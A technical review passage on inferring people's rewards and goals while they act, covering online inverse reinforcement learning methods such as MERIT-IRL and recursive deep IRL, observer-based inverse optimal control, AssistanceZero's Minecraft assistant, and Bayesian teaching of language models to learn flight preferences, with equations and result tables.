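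Lu and colleagues still saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's actual behavior. Some predicted paths went straight through obstacles. People also often changed course because of the robot, which the model does not account for.

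## Updating a neural-network reward at every step

Most of the methods so far need a designer to list in advance the goals or features that might matter to the person. A neural network can make that list unnecessary by computing the reward directly from the raw state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. θ is then the network's weights. Even a small network has hundreds of weights, and a single weight rarely has a meaning on its own.

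Maintaining a full probability distribution over a reward network's many weights, θ, is impractical. With a particle filter, every particle would need its own policy. A Gaussian over 10,000 weights would need a covariance matrix with about 50 million distinct entries. Most methods therefore keep a single estimate of θ and improve it by gradient steps.

### Sessions and single actions

Much of the research published as online inverse reinforcement learning uses a stream of finished trajectories. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a series of sessions, each of which uses new demonstrations to update the previous estimate of the reward. They show that a 2017 method by Rhinehart and Kitani, which forecasts a person's activities from a body camera, fits this description with one session per goal. The method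 updates the reward weights only when the wearer reaches a goal, using everything observed since the previous one.

Arora and colleagues' own method allows for demonstrators who are sometimes out of sight. It fits a maximum entropy model with linear features, using samples from the model to fill in the hidden parts of each trajectory. It needs to keep only the average feature totals from earlier sessions, because it can combine them with the new averages by weighting each according to its number of trajectories.

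In the test simulation, a robot watches two guards patrol a hallway and then has to reach a certain cell unseen. The incremental version of the method learned about as accurately as a batch version and was up to four times as fast. With the guards fully visible, the robot using the incremental version succeeded in about 65 per cent of runs. The batch version never exceeded 40 per cent, partly because it often ran out of time.

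Arora and colleagues also bound the error when nothing is hidden. With K features and N trajectories, the log-likelihood of the data under the learned weights falls more than ε below that under the true weights with probability at most

2K exp(−Nε²(1 − γ)² / 2K²)

With six features, as in the patrol, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula requires about 39,000 trajectories for 95 per cent confidence. Such bounds are usually loose, but this one gives no useful guarantee to an observer who has seen only part of one trajectory.

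A session can also be as short as a single action. A 2010 method by Jin and colleagues, which Arora and colleagues include in their framework, updates the reward after every state-action pair. The size of the update depends on the difference in value between the observed action and the action predicted by the current reward. To make that prediction, the method must solve the planning problem again at every step.

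### One policy update and one reward update

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, update a neural-network reward after every action without solving the planning problem each time. They call their algorithm MERIT-IRL. Its loss at step t is

Lₜ(θ) = −γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + (λγᵗ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward with weights θ, so the first term is small when the observed action is likely under that policy. The second term keeps θ close to θ̄, a prior value learned from other tasks, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

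Minimising the sum of these losses is similar to finding a MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄, but the discount gives later actions less weight. At γ = 0.99, the 400th action has about 2 per cent of the weight of the first. Filters that allow for a change of mind favour recent actions instead, so MERIT-IRL suits a demonstrator whose reward stays the same. The loss also adds another copy of the prior term at every step, whereas Bayes' rule includes the prior only once, so the pull towards θ̄ never fades relative to the evidence.

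After each observation, MERIT-IRL does the following:

1. It computes the soft Q-values of its current policy under the current reward.
2. It updates the policy once, making the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value.
3. It runs the new policy twice, once from the start of the task and once from the demonstrator's latest state and action.
4. It uses the two runs to estimate the gradient of the total loss so far, and moves θ one step down this gradient.

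For continuous tasks, one update of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can replace the first two steps. A single update does not make the policy optimal for the current reward, so the policy lags behind the reward. Liu and Zhu reduce this lag by making the reward's step size proportional to 1/√(t + 1), which slows the reward's changes over time so that the policy can catch up.

### Why it completes the prefix

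The second run, from the demonstrator's latest state, gives the unfinished trajectory an ending. The reason for this follows from the loss. When the dynamics are deterministic, the intermediate soft values cancel, as they did for the trajectory model, and the discounted log-probabilities of the actions so far add up to

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹v(sₜ₊₁) − v(s₀)

The term v(sₜ₊₁) replaces the integral over possible futures. Its gradient is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients along a run of the soft-optimal policy from sₜ₊₁. The algorithm estimates this gradient by continuing the trajectory with its own policy. The continuation estimates the value of the current position under the current reward and is not evidence about what the demonstrator will do.

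A simpler method would compare the prefix with the first t steps of the policy's own run, as if the task ended there. Suppose a person starts midway between a kitchen and a lounge, five steps from each, and the observer watches for 20 steps. The reward has two weights, one multiplied by the number of steps spent in the kitchen and the other by the number spent in the lounge. The current policy goes to either room with equal probability and then stays there. The person takes three steps towards the kitchen. From there, the policy would go on to the kitchen 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected number of steps in each room, without discounting.

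| | Kitchen | Lounge |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first three steps | 0 | 0 |
| Policy's first three steps | 0 | 0 |
| Difference between prefixes | 0 | 0 |
| Person's three steps, completed by the policy | 12 | 1.8 |
| Policy's full run from the start | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Difference between full trajectories | +4.5 | −5.7 |

The observer learns nothing from comparing the prefixes, because nobody can reach either room in three steps, but comparing full trajectories raises the weight on the kitchen and lowers the weight on the lounge.

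These are averages, but MERIT-IRL makes only one run of each kind per observation, and a single run spends either 15 steps in the kitchen or none. In one update out of ten, the completed run would end in the lounge and the run from the start would end in the kitchen, so both weights would move the wrong way. Averaging out this noise takes many small updates.

### A prior learned from other tasks

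One unfinished trajectory is very little data for a neural network, so Liu and Zhu train θ̄ beforehand on related tasks, which have the same states, actions and dynamics as the new task but different rewards. For each related task, the training procedure adapts θ̄ to a single trajectory and tests the result on many other trajectories from the same demonstrator. It then changes θ̄ to improve the average test result. Starting from the trained θ̄, one trajectory is enough to learn a good reward. This starting point need not be the average reward of the training tasks.

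This works only if the new demonstrator resembles the earlier ones. In the tests with simulated robots, the reward depends on a target speed. Liu and Zhu trained the prior on 50 tasks with target speeds between 0 and 3, and tested the algorithm on targets between 1.5 and 2, near the middle of that range. The results do not show how quickly the algorithm would learn a target speed outside the range, such as 5.

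### What the regret bounds guarantee

Online learning theory judges an algorithm by its regret, the total loss minus the loss of the best single θ chosen in hindsight:

regret = Σ Lₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σ Lₜ(θ)

If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average excess loss per step tends to zero. With a neural network, the loss can have many separate minima, and finding the lowest is generally too hard. Liu and Zhu therefore bound the local regret, which measures the slope of the average loss so far:

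local regret = Σₜ ‖(1/(t + 1)) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)‖², with i running from 0 to t

A small value means that θₜ is usually near a point where the average loss is flat. That point may still be a poor local minimum.

Liu and Zhu prove that the expected local regret grows no faster than √T log T. If the demonstrator's reward and the learned reward are both linear, the ordinary regret grows no faster than log T. Both results require that the reward and its gradient change at most in proportion to the change in θ, and that the distribution over states approaches a fixed distribution exponentially fast under any policy.

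The second assumption is stronger than it looks because Liu and Zhu define the fixed distribution as a discounted average over the whole run. If an agent walks one step to a chair and stays there, it is certainly at the chair from then on, but the discounted average still gives the starting point a weight of 1 − γ. The two distributions never converge, so even this simple case violates the assumption as written.

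The discount also makes the bounds easy to satisfy. The factors γᵗ add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, however long the trajectory. If an observer leaves θ at θ̄ and ignores every action, the sum of its loss gradients therefore stays bounded. Their average shrinks like 1/t, and the sum of the squared averages stays below a constant. With bounded rewards and a finite set of actions, so does the observer's ordinary regret. Bounds that grow with T therefore do not distinguish an algorithm that learns from one that does not, and the case for MERIT-IRL depends on its experiments.

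Even a much tighter regret bound would not guarantee recovering the true reward. Regret measures how well the learned reward predicts actions and how far it is from the prior, and different rewards can predict the same actions equally well.

### Tests on simulated demonstrators

Liu and Zhu tested the algorithm on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper). The demonstrator ran for 1,000 steps, which the algorithm saw one at a time. The demonstrator lost reward in proportion to the difference between its speed and the target speed. Liu and Zhu also tested versions of the algorithm without the learned prior, with a direct comparison of prefixes instead of completion, or with both changes, as well as a "hindsight" method that learned from the whole trajectory at once.

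Another test simulated an investor trading the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index at real prices over the 252 trading days of 2021. The investor's reward was profit minus a penalty for buying stocks whose turbulence, a measure of how much their prices fluctuate, exceeded a personal limit. The table gives each learned policy's total reward after the full trajectory, averaged over ten test tasks.

| Task | Neither | Prior only | Completion only | MERIT-IRL | Hindsight | Demonstrator |
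|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −765 | −548 | −387 | −215 | −209 | −182 |
| Walker | −1,349 | −962 | −892 | −655 | −648 | −634 |
| Hopper | −1,112 | −691 | −670 | −477 | −456 | −422 |
| Stock trading | 72 | 192 | 257 | 387 | 390 | 403 |

Completing the prefix helped more than the prior did in all four tasks, though only slightly more for Hopper. On HalfCheetah, MERIT-IRL came close to the demonstrator's performance after 40 per cent of the trajectory, but needed more than 90 per cent without the prior. In stock trading, it came close after 140 days, or 56 per cent of the trajectory.

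Comparing prefixes directly worked poorly even at the end, when the prefix was the whole trajectory. The shrinking step size probably explains part of this. By step 1,000, the step size is about a thirtieth of its initial value, so the algorithm can no longer undo what it learned from short prefixes.

In the last experiment, an armed attacker moves through a simulated building towards a target, and an observer tries to identify the target in time to evacuate people. On the 140-step path, the observer could not tell the target from the learned reward at step 40, but could locate it roughly by step 60 and precisely by step 80. By step 80, the learned policy also reached the target every time. The observer had no list of possible targets, which makes the problem harder than in shared control, where the system chooses between a few known goals.

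All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated, and none of them hesitated, changed goals or planned badly as people do. For the robots and the investor, the researchers measured the performance of the learned policy, not the accuracy of the reward. A policy can imitate a demonstrator well in familiar conditions even if the learned reward is wrong.

### A second-order update

MERIT-IRL updates θ in steps whose size follows a fixed schedule. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) instead adapt the step to the curvature of the loss. They aim to infer the goals of adversaries, which an observer must do quickly and from little data. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

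They begin with the trajectory model, in which the negative log-likelihood is the cost of the demonstration plus log Z(θ). The logarithm of a sum over trajectories does not split into one term per observation. Ghanem and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound, which holds if the cost and the density of the sampled trajectories are bounded. Without the constants, the new loss is

Σ [c_θ(demonstrated sample i) − c_θ(policy sample i)]

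where c_θ is the cost that the network computes. Minimising it makes the demonstrator's behaviour cheaper and the policy's own behaviour more expensive. In the experiments, each sample is one time step of a recorded trajectory. The update thus compares the two at the same step, without completing the prefix. The policy itself does look ahead, because it comes from a planner that simulates many possible futures under the current cost.

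The derivation of the update takes one step of Newton's method. Suppose a quadratic centred on the current estimate, with inverse curvature P, summarises all earlier losses. A penalty on large changes between steps adds a matrix Q to P, which keeps the algorithm responsive to new data. Let g be the gradient of the new term and D its matrix of second derivatives. The total loss near the current estimate is then approximately

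½ δᵀ(P + Q)⁻¹δ + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀDδ

where δ is the change in θ. Setting the slope to zero gives

P(new) = [(P + Q)⁻¹ + D]⁻¹ and θ(new) = θ(old) − P(new) g

The algorithm can now discard the observation, since P and θ are all that the next step needs.

An extended Kalman filter has the same structure. For a hidden parameter that changes only by small random steps, its prediction step adds Q to the covariance. Its correction step is also a Newton step, but on a sum of squared prediction errors. It uses JᵀR⁻¹J in place of D, where J is the derivative of the predicted observation with respect to θ and R is the covariance of the observation noise. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so an observation never increases the filter's uncertainty.

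### Whether P is a belief

D is the difference between two matrices of second derivatives, one for the demonstrator's sample and one for the policy's, and it can be negative. Suppose there is a single weight and P + Q = 0.01.

| D | New P |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.01 |
| −50 | 0.02 |
| −150 | −0.02 |

A variance cannot be negative, and in the last row the update moves θ uphill. If the cost is linear in θ, D is always zero and P grows by Q at every step, so uncertainty would appear to grow with more data. The loss is then also linear and has no minimum, like the likelihood behind the fixed-rate rule for physical corrections, because the upper bound has removed the normaliser that would have limited the weights.

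P is therefore not a usable belief, so a robot could not use it to decide how cautious to be. Ghanem and colleagues call P an adaptive step size and say the algorithm is not a Kalman filter, although they also describe its updates as "uncertainty-aware".

The matrix P is also hard to scale, because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. It is manageable only because the networks are small. The network with the largest layer in the experiments, 128 units, has 641 weights, so P has about 411,000 entries. With a million weights, it would have a trillion. Ghanem and colleagues suggest approximations, such as keeping only blocks along the diagonal, but had not yet tried them.

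### Benchmarks and a radar

In the benchmark tests, each method learned from the same single trajectory of a trained agent in every episode. The scores below are averages over all training episodes, and a score of 1 equals the demonstrator's reward.

| Task | Recursive method | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| MountainCar | 0.68 | 0.253 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.496 | −0.226 |
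| Hopper | 0.803 | 0.799 |

An average over all episodes depends on how fast a method learns as well as on its final result. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the recursive method matched the demonstrator within one episode. Its lead on Hopper was negligible, and on HalfCheetah the standard deviation between runs was 0.59. The other methods learned in batches, and all used the same planner in place of their usual policies. The comparison did not include MERIT-IRL, whose HalfCheetah scores are not comparable because they come from a different reward.

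An episode took about 30 seconds for CartPole, or roughly 0.2 seconds per step, and two minutes for Walker, or roughly 0.6 seconds per step. A CartPole step represents 0.02 seconds of simulated time, so the observer was about ten times too slow to keep up with a real pole.

In the adversarial test, a moving target learns the reward of a radar that is chasing it. The radar, which was also simulated, tries to stay where it can locate the target most precisely. When the radar followed the learned reward instead of its own, it averaged 925 units of true reward over five runs, compared with 423 for the best of three other methods.

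### How varied the motion must be

Control theorists have studied guarantees about the reward weights themselves, which regret bounds do not provide. They usually assume known linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Under these assumptions, optimal behaviour satisfies equations at every moment that are linear in the unknown weights. Self, Coleman and colleagues use these equations in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* so that the observer can solve for the weights directly, without planning.

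The simplest case has a position x and a control u that sets its velocity. The agent minimises the total of qx² + ru², and the cost-to-go is sx² for some unknown s. Optimal control requires

ru = −sx and 2sxu + qx² + ru² = 0

Scaling all the costs would not change the behaviour, so the observer has to fix one weight, say r = 1. If the agent is at x = 3 and applies u = −6, the first equation gives s = 2. The second becomes −72 + 9q + 36 = 0, so q = 4, and this single observation determines the cost exactly. If the agent is at rest at x = 0, both equations reduce to 0 = 0 and leave s and q undetermined.

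With more unknowns, the observer needs several different observations. Self and colleagues' simulated system has two state variables and five unknown weights, and each moment supplies two equations. If the state only moves along a straight line through the origin, later moments repeat the same equations at a different scale, and the weights remain ambiguous. The usual requirement is persistence of excitation. If A(τ) is the matrix of coefficients at time τ, there must be positive constants α₁, α₂ and δ such that, for every t,

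α₁I ≤ ∫ A(τ)ᵀA(τ) dτ ≤ α₂I, integrating from t to t + δ

The lower bound means that every stretch of length δ contains some information about every combination of weights. Self and colleagues prove that their basic observer converges to the true weights when this condition holds.

The condition is hard to check during operation, so a second version stores measurements from several past moments and can check whether they determine all the weights. Its error stays bounded even if the motion later becomes uninformative, and tends to zero if varied data keep arriving. In simulation, a version with Kalman gains recovered the five weights almost perfectly from noiseless measurements. The average error per weight was about 5 per cent when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 28 per cent when it was 1.0.

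The simulated agent's motion was varied because the researchers added sine and cosine waves to its optimal control. A person reaching for a cup has no reason to move like this. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) extends the theory to nonlinear systems and noisy observations of a finite trajectory. Its version of the condition requires the trajectory to cover every state the demonstrator would visit with non-negligible probability, which an observer cannot expect from the first half of a new task.

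If the dynamics are also unknown, even varied motion is not enough to identify the reward. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) estimates the dynamics and the cost together from one trajectory that satisfies the excitation condition, but it guarantees convergence only to one of a set of equivalent solutions. Neural-network rewards are even harder to identify because the equations are no longer linear in the weights. Neither MERIT-IRL nor the recursive method tests whether the motion so far has been varied enough.

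### Learning while taking part

An observer that takes part in the task can influence the behaviour it sees. Two members of the group behind MERIT-IRL co-wrote *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One of its examples is a robot that opens doors for a person in a maze, where the two may have different goals. The person cannot open the doors, so the robot's choices affect both the person's path and the evidence about where the person wants to go.

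In each round, the learner collects a batch of complete interactions and takes several gradient steps to fit the other party's reward. It then adjusts its policy to increase its own reward. Mao and colleagues estimate the gradient for this policy update by changing all the parameters at once and measuring the effect, so computation grows linearly with trajectory length instead of quadratically.

They prove convergence at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds, each with new interactions. The learner waits for complete interactions, so this is again learning in sessions. The robot in the maze would not change its estimate of the reward during the person's current walk, but it could use what it learned from that walk during the next one.

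## Training a network to infer what a user wants from the history so far

MERIT-IRL and the recursive method adjust a network's weights while the person is still acting. A designer can instead do all the training beforehand, on simulated people whose reward parameter θ is known. During the task the weights stay fixed, and the network turns the history so far into an estimate of θ. This is amortised inference, so called because it spreads the cost of one long training run over every later use. It works as follows:

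1. Draw θ from a prior and simulate a person who acts on it.
2. Stop the simulation at various steps, and train the network to predict θ, or something that depends on θ, from the history up to each one.
3. After training on many simulated people, run the network on a real person's history after every action.

Step 3 takes a single forward pass, one calculation from the network's input to its output. The planning happens in step 1, so the system doesn't have to plan for every candidate θ during the task. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) contrasts this amortised inference with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from scratch on each new data set and needs an explicit likelihood rather than just a simulator. *MAVRL* (2026) uses amortised inference to learn rewards from several types of human feedback, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental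 Design* (2026) uses it to infer people's cognitive parameters from their trajectories.

### Why the output approaches the posterior

The usual training objective is the log loss, −log q(θ | h), where q(θ | h) is the probability that the network gives to the true θ after history h. Among all the simulated people who produce the same history, the average loss is

−Σ p(θ | h) log q(θ | h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

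Here p is the true posterior and H(p) is its entropy, which does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far q is from p, and is zero only when they are equal. With enough examples and a flexible enough network, minimising the loss therefore brings the network's output closer to the posterior.

The example with two candidate rewards, A and B, provides a check. Suppose we simulate 1,000 people at β = 1, half of whom want A and half B. About 267 of those who want A begin with two actions that fit A, and so do about 36 of those who want B. The network has to give the same output for all 303 because their histories are identical.

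| Probability the network gives to A | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.56 |

The loss is lowest at 267/303 = 0.88, the same belief that Bayes' rule gives after two such actions, although the network has never used Bayes' rule or the likelihood formula.

This is the posterior for the simulated population, regardless of what real people are like. If only 100 of the 1,000 had wanted A, the best output would be 0.45. If half had wanted A but all had acted with β = 2, the best output would be 0.98.

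### Predicting each component separately

When θ has many components, the network usually outputs a separate distribution for each. Suppose a person will build two walls, either both of brick or both of wood, with equal probability. The best separate predictions give each wall a 0.5 chance of being brick. Multiplying them gives every combination a probability of 0.25, including the two mixed ones that never occur.

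Predicting each component separately does no harm if the reward is a sum over components, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the separate probabilities. It matters if the assistant needs to know whether the walls will match, or needs to draw one complete design from its belief. The network can still learn that the walls are related. Once the person has started the first wall in brick, that choice is part of the history, and the prediction for the second wall can shift to brick as well. *ALINE* (2025) points out that separate predictions can be extended to a joint distribution by making them one after another, each conditional on the earlier ones. This takes more computation, since each prediction has to wait for the one before it.

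### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies amortised inference to an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the assistant's. A random draw fixes θ at the start, and only the person knows it. If the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving a POMDP with θ as the hidden part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", two years after Fern and colleagues described "hidden-goal MDPs".

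In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, the person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and θ is the design. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, too many for a filter to list.

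A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the history from step to step, has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- the total reward to expect from now on
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

The network predicts the goal for each position separately, which suits this reward because each placement or removal affects only one position. Suppose a position is empty and the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 and air 0.3. Placing stone has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to leave the position empty.

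The assistant plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses the same kind of search, but it knows the rules that determine the next state and the reward. An assistant doesn't know θ, so it has to predict both. At each simulated step, the search chooses an assistant action that has done well so far or that it has seldom tried. It then samples a human action from the network's prediction, works out the new state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:

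R̂ = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) p̂(θ | h′), with the sum over all θ

The history h′ includes the simulated human action, so the goal prediction changes along each branch. In the example with two walls, placing brick in the second wall has an expected reward of 0 at the start, but this rises to 1 in a branch where the person first lays a brick. The search can therefore find that waiting is worthwhile, which the QMDP shortcut cannot do.

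Training alternates between playing games with this search and updating the network. The updates train the network to bring its action probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predicted total closer to the reward received, and to reduce the log loss of its goal and human-action predictions. The goal prediction tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised it for moving too far from its earlier outputs.

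### Help for simulated builders and real ones

The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to act without separately predicting the goal or searching. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated person on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the person | Share of house built by assistant |
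|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, most of an assistant's placements are wrong, so PPO learns to build almost nothing. Adding a goal-prediction loss to PPO did not improve the assistant. AssistanceZero's advantage therefore seems to come from planning with its goal predictions, not just from making them. After training, AssistanceZero did equally well without search, choosing actions directly from the network's output, so inferring the goal and choosing an action take one forward pass.

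The simulated person matters as much as the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, with an experienced player assisting in half the sessions, and used the data to build and compare eight human models. Two models learned only to maximise reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with a search for reward, using a method called piKL. The table shows four of the eight models. Cross-entropy is the average log loss on people's real actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

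| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build far too well and predict people's actions badly. Imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate, so it falls behind real builders. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. This is evidence against using the Boltzmann model as a simulator here, but it doesn't show how well the model would work as a likelihood in simpler tasks.

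Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant, AssistanceZero, with piKL and compared it with one built like a language model. For the second assistant, they trained a network to predict the simulated person's next action without seeing the goal, then fine-tuned it to imitate the human assistant. Working with the simulated person, the imitator built about 3 per cent of the house and AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. The imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence about imitation with plentiful data.

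Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others of the same kind.

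These results show that an assistant trained on simulated people can help real ones, even when the simulator is based on recordings of only five people. But the participants were copying a blueprint visible on their screens, so they had no reason to change their minds. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant might be much less helpful to someone building a bridge.

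### Learning a traveller's preferences from choices

Language models can also do amortised inference, since they turn a history of text into a prediction. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how well these models infer a user's preferences about flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The evidence is a series of complete, separate choices rather than one physical trajectory, so the observer has no unfinished path to score and needs no cost-to-go. It still revises its belief after every choice, using the same recursive update.

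The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. θ gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, few enough for an exact observer. Simulated users always choose the flight with the highest reward, so the likelihood is 1 for every θ that ranks the chosen flight first and 0 for the rest. If three flights differ only in price and the user picks the cheapest, the observer eliminates the 250 candidates with a positive weight on price and keeps the other 374. It recommends flights using the average θ under its belief.

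After each round, Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 new sets of flights. The exact observer was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Most off-the-shelf language models hardly improved after the first round. The best, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45 to 58 per cent, and people who took the assistant's role reached 47 per cent. Gemma 2, a smaller model, did no better with step-by-step reasoning or with 30 rounds instead of five. Its recommendations hardly improved even when the prompt described the exact observer's belief, so inferring what the user wanted was not its only problem.

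Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 simulated conversations. In "oracle teaching", the simulated assistant always recommends the flight the user will choose. In "Bayesian teaching", it recommends the flight the exact observer would recommend, which is often the wrong one in early rounds.

| Model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
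| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

These accuracies were measured after five rounds. Surprisingly, training on the exact observer's educated guesses works better than training on users' true choices. By the log-loss argument, a flexible enough network trained on the true choices should also learn the right probabilities. The observer's recommendations probably work better because they are a less noisy target. They depend only on the history, whereas the user's choice also depends on preferences that the history has not yet revealed. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant gain from more training examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation. Errors alone do not help, since Gemma reached only 45 per cent accuracy when 40 per cent of the oracle's answers were random mistakes.

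The training carried over to other tasks. On a hotel task, Bayesian teaching raised Gemma's accuracy from 37 to 66 per cent. On a shopping task with real products, where nobody could specify an exact observer, it raised accuracy from 54 to 73 per cent. Training directly on the shopping task gave an accuracy of 84 per cent.

### Whether the models hold a belief

Bayesian teaching trains a model to copy the observer's recommendations rather than its probabilities, so a good score does not prove that the model represents a belief. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such a belief inside the fine-tuned versions of Gemma. After Bayesian teaching, the model made the same recommendation as the exact observer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent after oracle teaching. It also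 put more probability on its chosen flight than the observer did, as one would expect from a model trained on single answers.

The researchers could read an approximate belief about the user from the middle layers of both models. To test whether the models used this belief, they replaced part of the internal state with a pattern typical of users with a different preference. A model that uses its belief should change its recommendation exactly when the observer would. The Bayesian-taught model matched the observer with 77 per cent accuracy, giving equal weight to cases that called for a change and cases that did not. The oracle-taught model scored 52 per cent, close to chance.

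Another experiment tested whether the model works like a filter, passing a belief from one round to the next. When the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model could only pass a belief forward, its agreement with the exact observer fell from 84 to 56 per cent. When the model could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell to 68 per cent. The model therefore seems closer to recomputing its belief from the whole history, though both restrictions reduced agreement.

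Without such training, language models can also fail to use what they infer. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) followed seven open-weight models turn by turn. Larger models were better at working out which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating. When estimating the bias of a coin, smaller models tended to update too little and larger ones too much. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates in strategic games were roughly Bayesian early on but got worse over long interactions. The models that Qiu and Samanta tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

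### When the simulated people are unlike real ones

The main objection to amortised inference is that a learned filter can be no better than the simulated people it was trained on. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which applies the method to statistics, states that the approximation is valid only for the range of data its simulator can produce. An explicit filter can also be misspecified, but it computes the likelihood of the person's actions, and a very low likelihood is a warning that the model may be wrong. A network that outputs only a belief gives no such warning. AssistanceZero could provide one because it also predicts the person's next action, but Laidlaw and colleagues use that prediction only for planning.

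Qiu and colleagues tested their models on 500 real people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. The choices matched the stated preferences only about 60 per cent of the time, and every method was less accurate than with simulated users. The fine-tuned models still improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching still beat oracle teaching. The original models did well from the start because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve.

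The Bayesian-taught models were also more accurate than the exact observer on real people, and Gemma was more accurate on simulated users who chose wrongly between 10 and 60 per cent of the time. The exact observer assumes that users never make mistakes, so one careless click can permanently eliminate the right answer. These results therefore don't show that a network can outperform Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues did not compare the models with an observer that used a Boltzmann likelihood.

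Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested the objection more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model in conversation with different simulated users, each with an aim hidden from the assistant. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

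| Comparison | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-played users | 57.3% |

Training with role-played users raised the assistant's score with those users but made no detectable difference to real people. In automated tests, role-play became more useful when it started from real opening messages and included varied personalities, but it remained less useful than the fine-tuned simulator. A larger fine-tuned simulator gave a clear gain, but using a larger model for role-play did not. These assistants do not output a belief about the user's aim, so the experiment tests training on simulated people in general rather than how accurately the assistants infer that aim.

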